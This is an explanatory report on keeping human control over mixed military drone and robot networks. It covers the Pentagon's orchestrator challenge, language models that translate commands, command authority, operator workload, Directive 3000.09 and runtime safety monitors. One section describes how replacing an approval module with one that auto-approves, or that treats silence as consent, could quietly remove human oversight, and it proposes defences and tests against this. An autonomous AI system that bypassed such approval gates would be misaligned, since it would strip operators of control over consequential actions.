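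NextGenDefense reported that the product had to be software only and work with existing military vehicles after minimal modification. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to give orders in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

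Because jamming or terrain might cut the radio link, the guidance for companies required the software to work with intermittent connections and show operators a realistic picture of what they could still control, "preventing false assumptions of control", as Breaking Defense quotes it. If a drone last reported 40 seconds ago, a single dot on the map is misleading. An accurate display would show the time since the last contact, a circle covering everywhere the drone could have flown since then, and what the drone will do if contact isn't restored.

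The Pentagon did not publish a list of competitors, so most of what is known about them comes from reporting by Bloomberg:

- SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered together and expected to work on the whole project, according to Manson, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*.
- OpenAI partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon selected, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). One of them was Applied Intuition.
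- Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).
- Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

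The contest was supposed to last six months, in five phases that began with software alone and moved on to real vehicles. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department announced that it had advanced the programme. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026), which carries the announcement, says that a team under Major Zack Laser leads the work and that the orchestrator reduces operators' workload. The department named no companies and promised results once the challenge is complete. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many machines one person directed, how often the software misinterpreted an order, or whether the displays met the requirement about false assumptions of control.

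In February, the company Scout AI (2026) released a video of a similar system. In the video, its Fury software turned a commander's spoken or written objective into actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. The company said that it used real machines, with no script or manual control. One successful run shows that the software can work, but not how often it does. It is unclear whether the demonstration was connected to the Pentagon's challenge.

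### Language models as translators and planners

A large language model can have a small or a large part in an orchestrator. In the smaller part it only translates. Suppose an operator says, "Search the eastern slope, stay fifty metres up, and keep away from the helicopter field." The order might then pass through these steps:

1. Speech software turns the sound into text.
2. The language model turns the text into a form with fixed fields: the task, the area, the height and the place to avoid.
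3. An ordinary program checks the form against the map and the drones' limits, and rejects an area that doesn't exist or a height no drone can reach.
4. A planner or an auction assigns the drones.
5. The screen shows the planned routes, and the operator approves or corrects them.

The check in the third step catches impossible orders but not wrong ones. If the speech software transcribes "fifty metres" as "fifteen metres", the program accepts the error because fifteen metres is also a valid height. The operator can still catch it in the fifth step if the screen displays the height prominently and the operator has time to read it.

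Small error rates add up over a long search. If the software misreads one order in a hundred, independently each time, an operator who gives 60 orders has a 45 per cent chance of at least one misreading, because 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ is about 0.45. If the operator notices nine out of ten misreadings on the screen, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is about 6 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and the Pentagon has not published the real ones for its challenge.

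In most of these designs, the language model also chooses the machines, puts the steps in order and changes the plan when something goes wrong. Ashfaq and colleagues propose such a design, with a language model at every level. Their example is a journey across a city by car, air taxi and car again. A supervising program receives the passenger's request and negotiates with the programs that manage the cars and air taxis. Planning programs break the journey into stages, and task programs break each stage into steps such as driving 50 metres along a street. Other programs represent the vehicles and the passenger.

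This design could adapt quickly, since a blocked street would require changing only one stage of the journey. But an early mistake could pass through several models, each of which might turn it into a more detailed and convincing plan. If a request passes through four models that are each correct 99 per cent of the time, about 4 per cent of requests will contain an error by the end. Ashfaq and colleagues suggest ways to evaluate the design but report no tests of it, so its real error rate is unknown.

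The small-drone experiment described earlier supports the more limited role, because the language model performed worst at ordering and checking the steps. Some defence officials also told Manson that generative AI should only translate and should not control how drones behave. In the Applied Intuition bid, OpenAI's technology would likewise convert commanders' instructions into digital ones but would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

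That boundary is sensible but less clear than it looks. In one sample order from the Pentagon's guidance, the vehicles must hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A civil equivalent would be "wait here unless someone needs help". Before any machine can carry out that order, something has to define "needs help". If the language model supplies the definition, it makes an operational decision even though it appears only to be translating. A stricter design would make the model choose from definitions that people had already approved, or ask the operator when none fits.

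Plain-language commands also hide how many choices the software has made. An operator who says "search the slope" may not realise that the software chose a height limit, the number of drones and the time at which they abandon the search, whereas an operator who sets the height in a menu knows that there is a limit. The routes on the screen show some of those choices, but only while the group is small enough for one person to check them. How small depends on the task and the display.

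### Who runs the American programmes

Whoever buys the orchestrator also needs some authority over the machines it directs, and the Pentagon rearranged that authority twice in 2026. In a 29 June memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the office of Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, reports that the office covers small drones, ground robots, uncrewed boats and the software that coordinates them. It can order the services to move money between programmes and stop any system from reaching the troops. It also oversees the two organisations that launched the orchestrator challenge, according to Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026).

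This brings much of the American robot fleet closer to the directed type of system of systems, since one office can require a common stop command or a common way to withdraw a task. The office does not control the largest programmes, as the Air Force keeps control of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy of its medium-sized uncrewed ship. An orchestrator that directs small drones alongside one of those aircraft would still need an agreement between separate owners.

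On 30 September Hegseth also announced a military command for autonomous systems. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it under Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs legislation from Congress. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's first working capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

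The Army is reorganising too. Demarest (2026) reports in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that the day after Hegseth's speech, the Army's acting secretary ordered the service to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and put a senior official in charge of buying autonomous systems. The Army already had a mission autonomy office whose job includes promoting modular architecture and common control across its robots, according to the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026).

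The new office is meant to be the single integrator of the military's robots. But Project Agincourt aims to move buying decisions and money to front-line units and to measure success by how quickly a problem gets a working solution in the field, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Its leaders add that "urgency does not excuse imprecision." A unit that buys its own drones can replace a poor one within weeks. But it may also connect a combination of drones to the orchestrator that the central office has never seen, and those drones may respond in different ways when a task is withdrawn.

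## Where the human stands in the network

An operator can withdraw a task from a mixed group of drones only if each drone recognises that the operator is entitled to give the order. This is hardly a problem with one robot and one remote control. In a network, several people and programs can send orders, so engineers have to build authority into the messages and the software.

### Who commands and who controls

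The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) separates two roles. The command entity is always a human and has the authority to decide who or what controls a machine. The control entity directs the machine and may be a person or a program. In the landslide search, the head of the rescue office could be the command entity for the ground robot. They could first authorise an operator in the truck to drive it, later authorise the orchestrator instead, and withdraw either authorisation at any time.

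The separation lets people hand over the driving while keeping command, but the department warns that this works only if the human commander has enough information and time to react.

The guide is inconsistent about who can authorise a control entity. Its glossary allows only the human command entity to do so, but its introduction also allows one control entity to authorise another. Under the introduction's version, the head of the office could authorise the orchestrator, which authorises a leader drone, which authorises three followers. A person is still in overall command, but may not know which program is directing a particular follower. The glossary's version is safer because every authorisation comes directly from a person, though someone in charge of thirty drones would spend a lot of time granting them. A compromise would be to let programs delegate only to machines on a list the commander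 has approved, and only for a fixed time.

The guide is clearer about how one operator hands a machine to another:

1. If the operators are in different places, they first establish two-way communication.
2. The first operator sends everything the second needs to run the machine.
3. The second operator confirms receipt.
4. The first operator tells the second to take control.

The first operator stays in control until the second has confirmed, so the machine is never without a controller. The procedure fails if the first operator's station breaks down halfway through. The department accepts that another operator may then have to take control without a proper handover, if that is possible. The second step is also easy to do badly, because the handover will look complete even if the first operator sends the ground robot's position and battery level but forgets to mention a footbridge that can't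 bear its weight.

### When two people give conflicting orders

The department recommends that a machine obey one authorised controller at a time, refuse commands from anyone else and report the refusal. This settles most conflicts, but like the lock described earlier, it could make the ground robot ignore the firefighter's stop command. The department also suggests in the guide that perhaps several people should be able to abort during range tests and training. A search with people on foot needs the same exception.

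If the robot obeys whichever order arrives last, a delayed order can override a newer stop. Suppose the operator in the truck sends "go forward" at noon over a poor radio link that delays the message by three seconds. One second after noon, the firefighter presses stop, and the robot receives the command at once. Two seconds later the older "go forward" arrives, and the robot sets off again towards the firefighter. The same thing happens if the truck has a higher level of authority than the firefighter.

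Under a better rule, a stop stays in force until a person deliberately releases it, as with the emergency stop buttons on factory machines. The owners must then agree on who may release it, because a robot that nobody can restart may block the only route.

The department also wants the abort function to be separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path, so that a single fault can't disable both. But it recommends an abort function only "if appropriate and feasible", and the whole guide is advisory. A programme can depart from any of it by recording its reasons and getting approval from the official responsible for accepting the risk.

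### Moving functions during a mission

Authority can also be divided by function. During a mission, decisions can move between levels of command as well as between people and machines, which the Army Science Board calls "dynamic autonomy". For example, route planning might pass from the ground robot to the truck when people enter the area, and from the truck to the regional office when a second search begins nearby.

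Sriganesh and colleagues built a control system for exploration robots with four modes. In full manual mode, the operator's commands drive the robot directly. In "smart joystick" mode, the operator picks the direction and the software steers around obstacles. In waypoint mode, the operator picks a destination. In exploration mode, the robot chooses where to go. Before changing mode, the robot checks that it can support the new one. For example, it won't enter smart joystick mode if its mapping software hasn't started, because it couldn't avoid obstacles.

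Switching control modes can be dangerous. An operator who switches from smart joystick to full manual but still expects the robot to avoid obstacles may drive it into a wall. The Department of Defense therefore asks that operators know throughout a mission when autonomous behaviour is in use. It also insists that a machine must never override a person's request to regain control. According to the guide, it is "completely unknown" whether designers can build full autonomy without the machine's goals diverging from human ones, so people need to be able to take over if that happens.

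Turning a function off can remove a protection that nobody knew depended on it. In the department's example, engineers remove a drone's remote-control function, which also removes the checks on all its incoming messages. A corrupted message then gets through, and the drone fails. The department wants programmes to assess the safety of every combination of functions. Ten functions that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and two such robots working together have more than a million, too many for any programme to test thoroughly. Limiting robots to a few named modes, as in the exploration robots, makes them less flexible but leaves few enough combinations for engineers to test and operators to remember.

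### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of machines that one operator can handle the "fan-out". A common formula estimates fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 50 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to five others.

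The formula describes an ideal operator who switches instantly between machines that never need help at the same moment. If the operator needs 10 seconds to recall what each drone was doing, the time per drone doubles and the result falls to 50 ÷ 20 + 1 = 3.5, or three whole drones. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such delays to a simulation in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), and the predicted number of aircraft fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators were slow to realise that an aircraft needed them. Putting a human on the loop doesn't remove the limit, since the prediction fell by 36 per cent even when operators only had to step in for exceptions.

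One operator can handle approvals for only a limited number of machines. If each machine sends one request every ten minutes and a careful decision takes one minute, ten machines take up all of the operator's time, leaving none to look at the map, answer the radio or rest.

The practical limit is lower. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness declined significantly at 16. The results suggested that performance suffers when people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By that measure, an operator could approve requests from seven machines.

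Requests also arrive unevenly. The table shows how long a request waits on average before the operator turns to it, assuming requests arrive at random and each decision takes exactly one minute.

| Machines | Share of the operator's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 70% | 70 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Even these figures are optimistic for a real search, because one event can trigger many requests. If fog makes ten drones request a new route at the same moment, the operator will reach the last one after nine minutes.

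In practice, operators are likely to spend less time on each decision. With thirty machines on the same schedule, an operator can keep up by spending 20 seconds on each request. The log would still record a person's approval for every action, so an approval count is poor evidence of human control unless the time spent on each decision is recorded too. As a partial remedy, the Department of Defense suggests that the system detect when the person or program in control is performing badly and warn the command entity.

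### Experiments with large robot teams

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which held its last field exercise in November 2021, aimed to let small military units use swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots in towns. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker studied one of its teams in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). The exercises took place at military training sites built to resemble towns, and each exercise used more vehicles than the last. Every ten minutes, the swarm commander reported on workload, stress and fatigue. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the commander also wore sensors. An algorithm used the readings to estimate five kinds of workload, including mental, visual and physical, and combined them into an overall score.

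The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on real missions.

This is compatible with a fan-out of six because the commander selected a prepared plan, called a play, and software assigned the robots to it, so the commander did not have to direct each robot individually. If the 50 and 10 seconds in the formula applied to a group of twenty drones instead of one, the same operator could direct six groups, or 120 drones. The number of separate decisions is therefore a better guide to workload than the number of robots. The Pentagon's orchestrator relies on the same principle.

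The OFFSET result is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but weak evidence that one person can check what each robot does. It comes from very few people, all trained on their own team's system. An operator can also complete a mission without noticing that one drone in a hundred is heading for the wrong roof. A few minutes of overload may make little difference to an hours-long search, but a request to descend near people could arrive in those minutes.

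DARPA's underground contest, held the same year, suggests that a count of one operator can also be misleading. According to Sriganesh and colleagues, one team gave its single operator human assistants, who reminded the operator of unfinished tasks. Another team built a software "copilot" that scheduled work for the operator and the robots together. An analysis of the contest still found that the human teammate was often the main limit on performance. In their later design, Sriganesh and colleagues try to reduce the load with a screen that offers only the actions possible at that moment. They also added a convoy mode, in which the operator drives the first robot and the others follow.

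Staffing will matter as much as software. In 2017 the Army Science Board found that a single robot generally needed several skilled soldiers to operate and maintain it. The November memo that Vincent obtained on the new autonomous warfare command set 4 December 2026 as the date for instructing the services on robotics career fields. Specialist operators would probably make better decisions than soldiers who supervise robots as an extra duty, but their capacity would still be limited.

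### What the Pentagon's directive requires

For weapons, the main US rule on human involvement is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't apply to unarmed machines such as the mapping drone.

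The directive does not require a human in the loop, although the Army Science Board described Pentagon policy as requiring one for robotic weapons. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that human judgment can mean broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not necessarily manual control. Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive them. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive also sets testing requirements.

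The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the 2023 version was still in force in mid-2026 and that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined. There is also no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026) argues for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the principle into law and make it more specific. Systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention and shutdown, and have a fail-safe route to manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

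These requirements would improve on the directive because engineers can check for a shutdown command but not for an "appropriate" level of judgment. A law would also be harder to change, since a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress. But the requirements the Arms Control Association lists do not limit the number of machines per operator. A system with five machines per operator and one with fifty could both comply, although one person could carefully supervise only the first.

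### Judging one machine or the whole chain

International organisations and military writers disagree about where to look for human control. One approach starts with the individual system and its user. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for limits on the targets of autonomous weapons and on where and for how long they are used. It also called for human supervision and the ability to switch the weapons off in time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, groups the means of control into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and arrangements for people to supervise it.

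The other approach follows a decision from the first sensor to the final action. Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli take this approach in *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (2020), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They describe how people shape a military decision at several stages, from political direction and planning to the final action. Many military authors find this approach more realistic because the person who takes the final action often relies on other people's work to decide what to do.

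Suppose that, in the earlier example of a warm boiler mistaken for a survivor, one person confirms the sighting, a second approves a route, and a third approves the ground robot's departure. If each independently catches nine errors out of ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if the second and third people see only a marker labelled "survivor", they can't check the sighting, and one error in ten gets through. Someone inspecting each machine separately would find a human approval every time but wouldn't see that only one person had looked at the evidence.

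At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may produce military targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The person responsible for approving those targets may have a working approval button but no time to check them.

The chain view also makes human control too easy to claim. An army could point to the engineer who set a detection threshold, the planner who chose the area and the officer who signed the order, even though none of them could stop the robot once it had set off. Having people involved doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Ramos (2026), a veteran of an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, whose title shows how badly that judgment can fail.

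Both approaches are needed, because a network must ensure that someone makes an informed decision about an action and that someone can prevent it. Judging the decision means looking at the whole chain, since the evidence may come from one machine and the action from another. Whether anyone could have prevented the action depends on the particular machine, because a stop command has to reach it in time.

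### Whether a software change could remove the human

In a modular robot, approval is an exchange of messages. The planner sends a request, the operator's screen displays it, and a "yes" or "no" comes back. If the part that returns the answer is a module, engineers could replace it with a program that returns "yes" to every request. The planner would work as before because it would receive the same message as when an operator approves.

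The Department of Defense's guide recommends "deterministic checkpoints", where a control entity, which may be an operator or a program, reviews what the software plans to do before the machine does it. For releasing weapons, the guide also accepts a control entity's consent in place of a person's, under criteria that the operator has set or verified beforehand. A software checkpoint can be an excellent safeguard because it doesn't suffer from fatigue and can check every request against a limit. But since a person or a program can fill the same role, an army can swap one for the other with little engineering work.

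A military would have reasons to remove the human approval step. If each decision takes one minute, thirty machines need at least three operators working without a break, or more than four if each is busy 70 per cent of the time. Removing the step would save nearly all of that labour and make the machines faster. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, although officials insisted that humans would always be in control.

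The change could be much less obvious than a program that always answers "yes". Engineers might have the module approve any request that a person hasn't answered within ten seconds, or send a person only the requests that the software flags as doubtful. An inspector who checked only that the approval screen was still there would find nothing wrong.

An army with modular robots could remove the human approval step overnight, across the whole fleet. The original contractor could also rewrite a closed robot to act without approval, and outsiders might find this harder to detect because the approval code could be scattered through the rest of the software. But the contractor's process is slow and expensive, which gives people time to object.

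A better reply from defenders of modularity is that the same speed lets an army add a safeguard. If a drone injures someone while descending, engineers could require human approval for every descent near people and send the new rule to every compatible drone that evening. With closed designs, they would have to wait for each manufacturer to change its product, and some might refuse. A separate approval module is also easier for an independent tester to find and examine.

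A modular architecture makes it possible to add human approval steps as well as remove them, but the pressures favor removal. An approval step takes staff and time every day, while its benefit is hard to see because it consists of accidents that don't happen. Removing the step saves both immediately, and any resulting harm may not appear for months. Without some further protection, modularity therefore seems more likely to weaken human control than to strengthen it.

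Whether software can bypass the human depends on where the design enforces approval. If the mission software both sends the request and acts on the answer, anyone who changes that software can remove the human. If the vehicle control software refuses certain actions without a recent approval from a person's terminal, new mission software can't get around the requirement. In the hybrid design described earlier, this check would fit naturally on the closed side.

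The approval gate also needs rules about who can change it. The rules could let engineers add approval requirements quickly, after a check that the extra stops are safe. Removing a requirement, or letting silence count as consent, should require the agreement of an office outside the unit that operates the robots, and every operator should see a notice of the change. The Department of Defense's guide includes part of this idea, as it would allow restrictions on who can switch off functions that exist specifically to reduce risk.

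A gate cannot verify that a person thought about a request before pressing "yes", so the number of machines per operator still needs a limit. A government that controls the whole fleet could also remove the gate, but it would have to do so openly, as a decision attributed to a named person, instead of through one line in a routine update.

A buyer can run a simple trial to check whether replacing one module lets the robots act without human approval. Engineers replace the approval module on a few unarmed robots with one that approves every request, then order the robots to start a task that should need a person's consent. If the robots start without that consent, human approval depends on nobody changing the module.

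## Limiting what a faulty module can do

An approval gate lets a person control a few important actions, but nobody can approve every movement a robot makes. If a new navigation program drives the ground robot towards a wall, the operator may react too late. Engineers guard against such faults with runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex module that is about to break a safety limit.

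### A monitor and a backup

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual arrangement. In the ground robot it would work like this:

1. The navigation program, which nobody has fully verified, proposes an action, such as continuing at 10 metres a second.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would put the robot a moment later, and whether the robot could still stop in time from there.
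3. If it could, the monitor passes the proposal on unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor blocks the proposal, and a trusted backup program brakes in a straight line.
5. The backup keeps control until the robot meets a release condition, such as standing still with a clear road ahead.

The second step needs the robot's stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow the robot. At 10 metres a second, with half a second's delay and braking of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 × 0.5 + 100 ÷ 8, or 17.5 metres. The monitor must act before the robot is that close to the wall. If it checks ten times a second, the robot travels a metre between checks, so the threshold should be at least 18.5 metres.

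A robot 10 metres from the wall at this speed hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no rule from the smaller set of safe states, from which the robot can keep obeying the rules. The monitor has to keep the robot in the smaller set.

The prediction is only as accurate as the figures it uses. If rain halves the robot's deceleration to 2 m/s², it needs 30 metres to stop. A monitor that still used the dry-road figure would start braking at 17.5 metres, and the robot would hit the wall at about 7 metres a second. Designers can assume the road is always wet, but then the robot will often stop when it doesn't need to.

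Needless stops are a safety problem too, because they give people a reason to turn the monitor off. The F-16 fighter has had a ground-collision monitor since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a hard turn and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The monitor rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot warned that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

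Runtime assurance suits modular robots because the monitor doesn't depend on how the navigation program works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers needn't verify the monitor again when they change the program. In the Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) argue that once a monitor is good enough for flight tests, testers can reuse it with any autonomy module and any aircraft that fit its interface.

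One monitor could supervise ten navigation programs on the same robot, but its braking figure would be wrong for a heavier robot with the same interface. Livermore and Leonard concede that the line between safe and unsafe is often unclear and hard to define in advance.

### Slowing down before the limit

A monitor that switches straight to full braking intervenes abruptly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* describes filtering, an alternative that makes small changes to commands to keep them within limits.

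 That 2022 analysis came from a project that aimed to make the first flight test of such a filter on a full-scale aircraft.

Many filters rely on a method that *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) applies to walking robots and cars. The engineer defines a safety margin, h, which is zero or more whenever the machine is safe. The filter then enforces two conditions:

h ≥ 0 and dh/dt ≥ −αh

The rate at which the margin changes is dh/dt, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The smaller the margin gets, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it must not shrink at all. An older theorem covers only what must happen at the edge of the safe region. As *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) explains, the barrier condition also guides the controller before the system reaches that edge.

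For the ground robot, the margin can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At a steady 10 metres a second, it shrinks by 10 metres every second. If α is 1 per second, the rule allows this until the margin falls to 10 metres, when the robot is 27.5 metres from the wall. The filter then has to slow the robot. If the robot were still moving at 10 metres a second with a margin of five metres, the rule would require braking of about 1.7 m/s². With no margin left, it would require 3.3 m/s², which the brakes can still deliver. A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but the robot then has to brake harder.

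*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a related filter on the X-62, the modified fighter. In September 2024 a pilot tried to break limits on height, area and g-force. The software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller programmed to fly a level U-turn, and gave the backup more weight as the aircraft neared a limit. The aircraft completed all 14 test points and stayed within the height and area limits.

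The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit. These flights are good evidence that the method works on a fast, real aircraft, but weaker evidence about AI, since a person supplied all the commands. Fourteen test points are also too few to reveal rare failures. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety software.

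### The Pentagon's safety precepts

The Department of Defense guide that separates command from control contains 36 precepts. Nine are programmatic and cover how managers run a project, twelve are operational and cover how the machine is used, and fifteen cover its design. One programmatic precept applies directly to modular robots because it calls for managers to assess the safety of reused parts, off-the-shelf parts and upgrades.

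The guide treats a runtime monitor as one kind of "deterministic checkpoint". Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify the checkpoint even when they can't verify the program it supervises.

Designers need to know the machine's mode and state to decide what a checkpoint should allow. The mode is what the machine is being used for, such as transit or maintenance, and the state is the condition it is in. For example, live wheel motors are acceptable in transit but dangerous while a mechanic is working on the axle. The guide's main text therefore defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the mode and surroundings, but its glossary defines it as one in which the machine can do no harm, which is impossible for a flying drone.

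These design precepts matter most for modular systems:

| Design precept | What it asks for | In the landslide search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A safe start, safe changes of mode, and no dangerous combinations of modes | The ground robot rejects "drive" in maintenance mode |
| 8 | An abort function that leads to a safe state | If one drone ignores a recall sent to the whole group, the operator can abort that drone alone |
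| 9 | Separation of safety software from other software | The braking monitor has its own processor |
| 10 | As few single faults as possible that cause serious risks | The monitor and the navigation program use different distance sensors |
| 11 | A preset safe state after a serious failure | A drone with a failing motor lands in a field that the operators chose beforehand |
| 13 | No effect on safety functions from newly learned behaviour until engineers validate it | A drone records a new way of landing but doesn't use it |

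Precepts 9 and 10 depend on each other. A separate processor for the monitor helps little if the monitor shares a laser scanner with the navigation program, because mud on the lens can blind both.

The guide suggests limiting how long a learned function runs, where it runs and how far it can influence the machine's movements. Operators might let a learned route planner direct the mapping drone for ten minutes, inside one square kilometre, at no more than eight metres a second. A monitor can enforce all three limits without information about how the planner works.

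The guide is less consistent about learning during a mission. It says a machine must not act on new behaviour before validation, but it also lets programmes weigh the benefits of unvalidated behaviour against the risks. Precept 13 partly resolves this by protecting only safety functions. But in a network it can be hard to tell which functions those are, since an image program on one drone can send another machine onto unstable debris. Also, if one of two identical drones keeps learning in the field, tests of the other no longer show how it will behave.

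### Interlocks, boundaries and lost links

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together, such as a lift moving while its doors are open. On the ground robot, a switch in the cargo door could cut power to the wheels whenever the door is open. If the switch acts directly on the power supply, no software update can remove the protection. The guide applies this principle to lasers, harmful radio energy and other hazards, and recommends keeping their power isolated until the operator intends to use them.

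Interlocks can also restrain the monitor. The F-16's system doesn't start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause a crash.

A geographic limit, or geofence, keeps a machine inside or outside an area. The monitor has to act well before the machine reaches the boundary. If the ground robot's satellite position can be wrong by five metres, the robot must start braking 22.5 metres from the line, which is its 17.5-metre stopping distance plus the error.

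Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. With separate monitors, the system might avoid the ground first and cross the geofence. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but the software that chooses between them needs more scrutiny.

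A machine needs a default behavior for when its radio link fails. The guide recommends that the machine switch to a safe state after a set period of silence, that the control station alert the operator at once, and that the machine distinguish planned silence from unexpected silence. The guide also gives examples, without names or dates, of how defaults go wrong. In one, a drone with no return point in its software flies on until it is out of range. In another, an uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable enters its preset "safe" state and spins until it runs out of fuel.

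A default that is safe for one machine can also endanger a group. Suppose the truck's radio fails and twelve drones lose their link at once. Each flies back to the truck, as its maker intended, and they all arrive at about the same time. The landing pad takes one drone every 30 seconds, so the last drone waits five and a half minutes. If each has enough battery to wait three minutes, seven can land on the pad and five can't, even though every drone would have passed a lost-link test on its own.

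Stopping has the same weakness. Suppose two ground robots drive in line at 10 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the first brakes for an obstacle at 4 m/s², stopping in 12.5 metres. The second carries a heavy load of water, so it brakes at only 2.5 m/s², and it starts braking half a second later. It needs 25 metres to stop but has only 22.5, so it hits the first robot at about 3.5 m/s. The first robot's monitor worked correctly, but to prevent the collision, the second robot's monitor would have to maintain a gap based on both robots' brakes.

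### The first Golden Horde flight

In December 2020 the US Air Force first flew Golden Horde, an experiment with munitions that exchange data after release. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), two weapons made contact and their software jointly selected targets within preloaded rules. Because of "an improper weapon software load", the resulting commands never reached the navigation system, and both weapons went to a "failsafe" location instead.

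The programme met nine of 13 objectives in this first test, according to Defense News' *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance*. The laboratory reported in *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) that a final flight with six weapons in May 2021 met all three of its objectives.

The fallback was a default that gave the weapons a destination when a command was missing, and it worked. But the official account doesn't describe a monitor that detected a bad decision. If the faulty software had sent a wrong location in the correct format, a default that responds only to missing commands would not have taken over. The weapons still hit the ground, so the "failsafe" location was safe only if people stayed away from it.

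A check before take-off might have caught the error more easily. Each module could report its software version and send a test command to the next, and the aircraft could block any release until every module in the chain had responded.

### What a monitor can't check

A monitor can check speed, distance or position against a numerical limit, but it has no comparable way to check what an object is. In the earlier example of a boiler mistaken for a survivor, the ground robot could drive to the boiler at a permitted speed, along a permitted route, and stop at a safe distance, so the monitor would not intervene.

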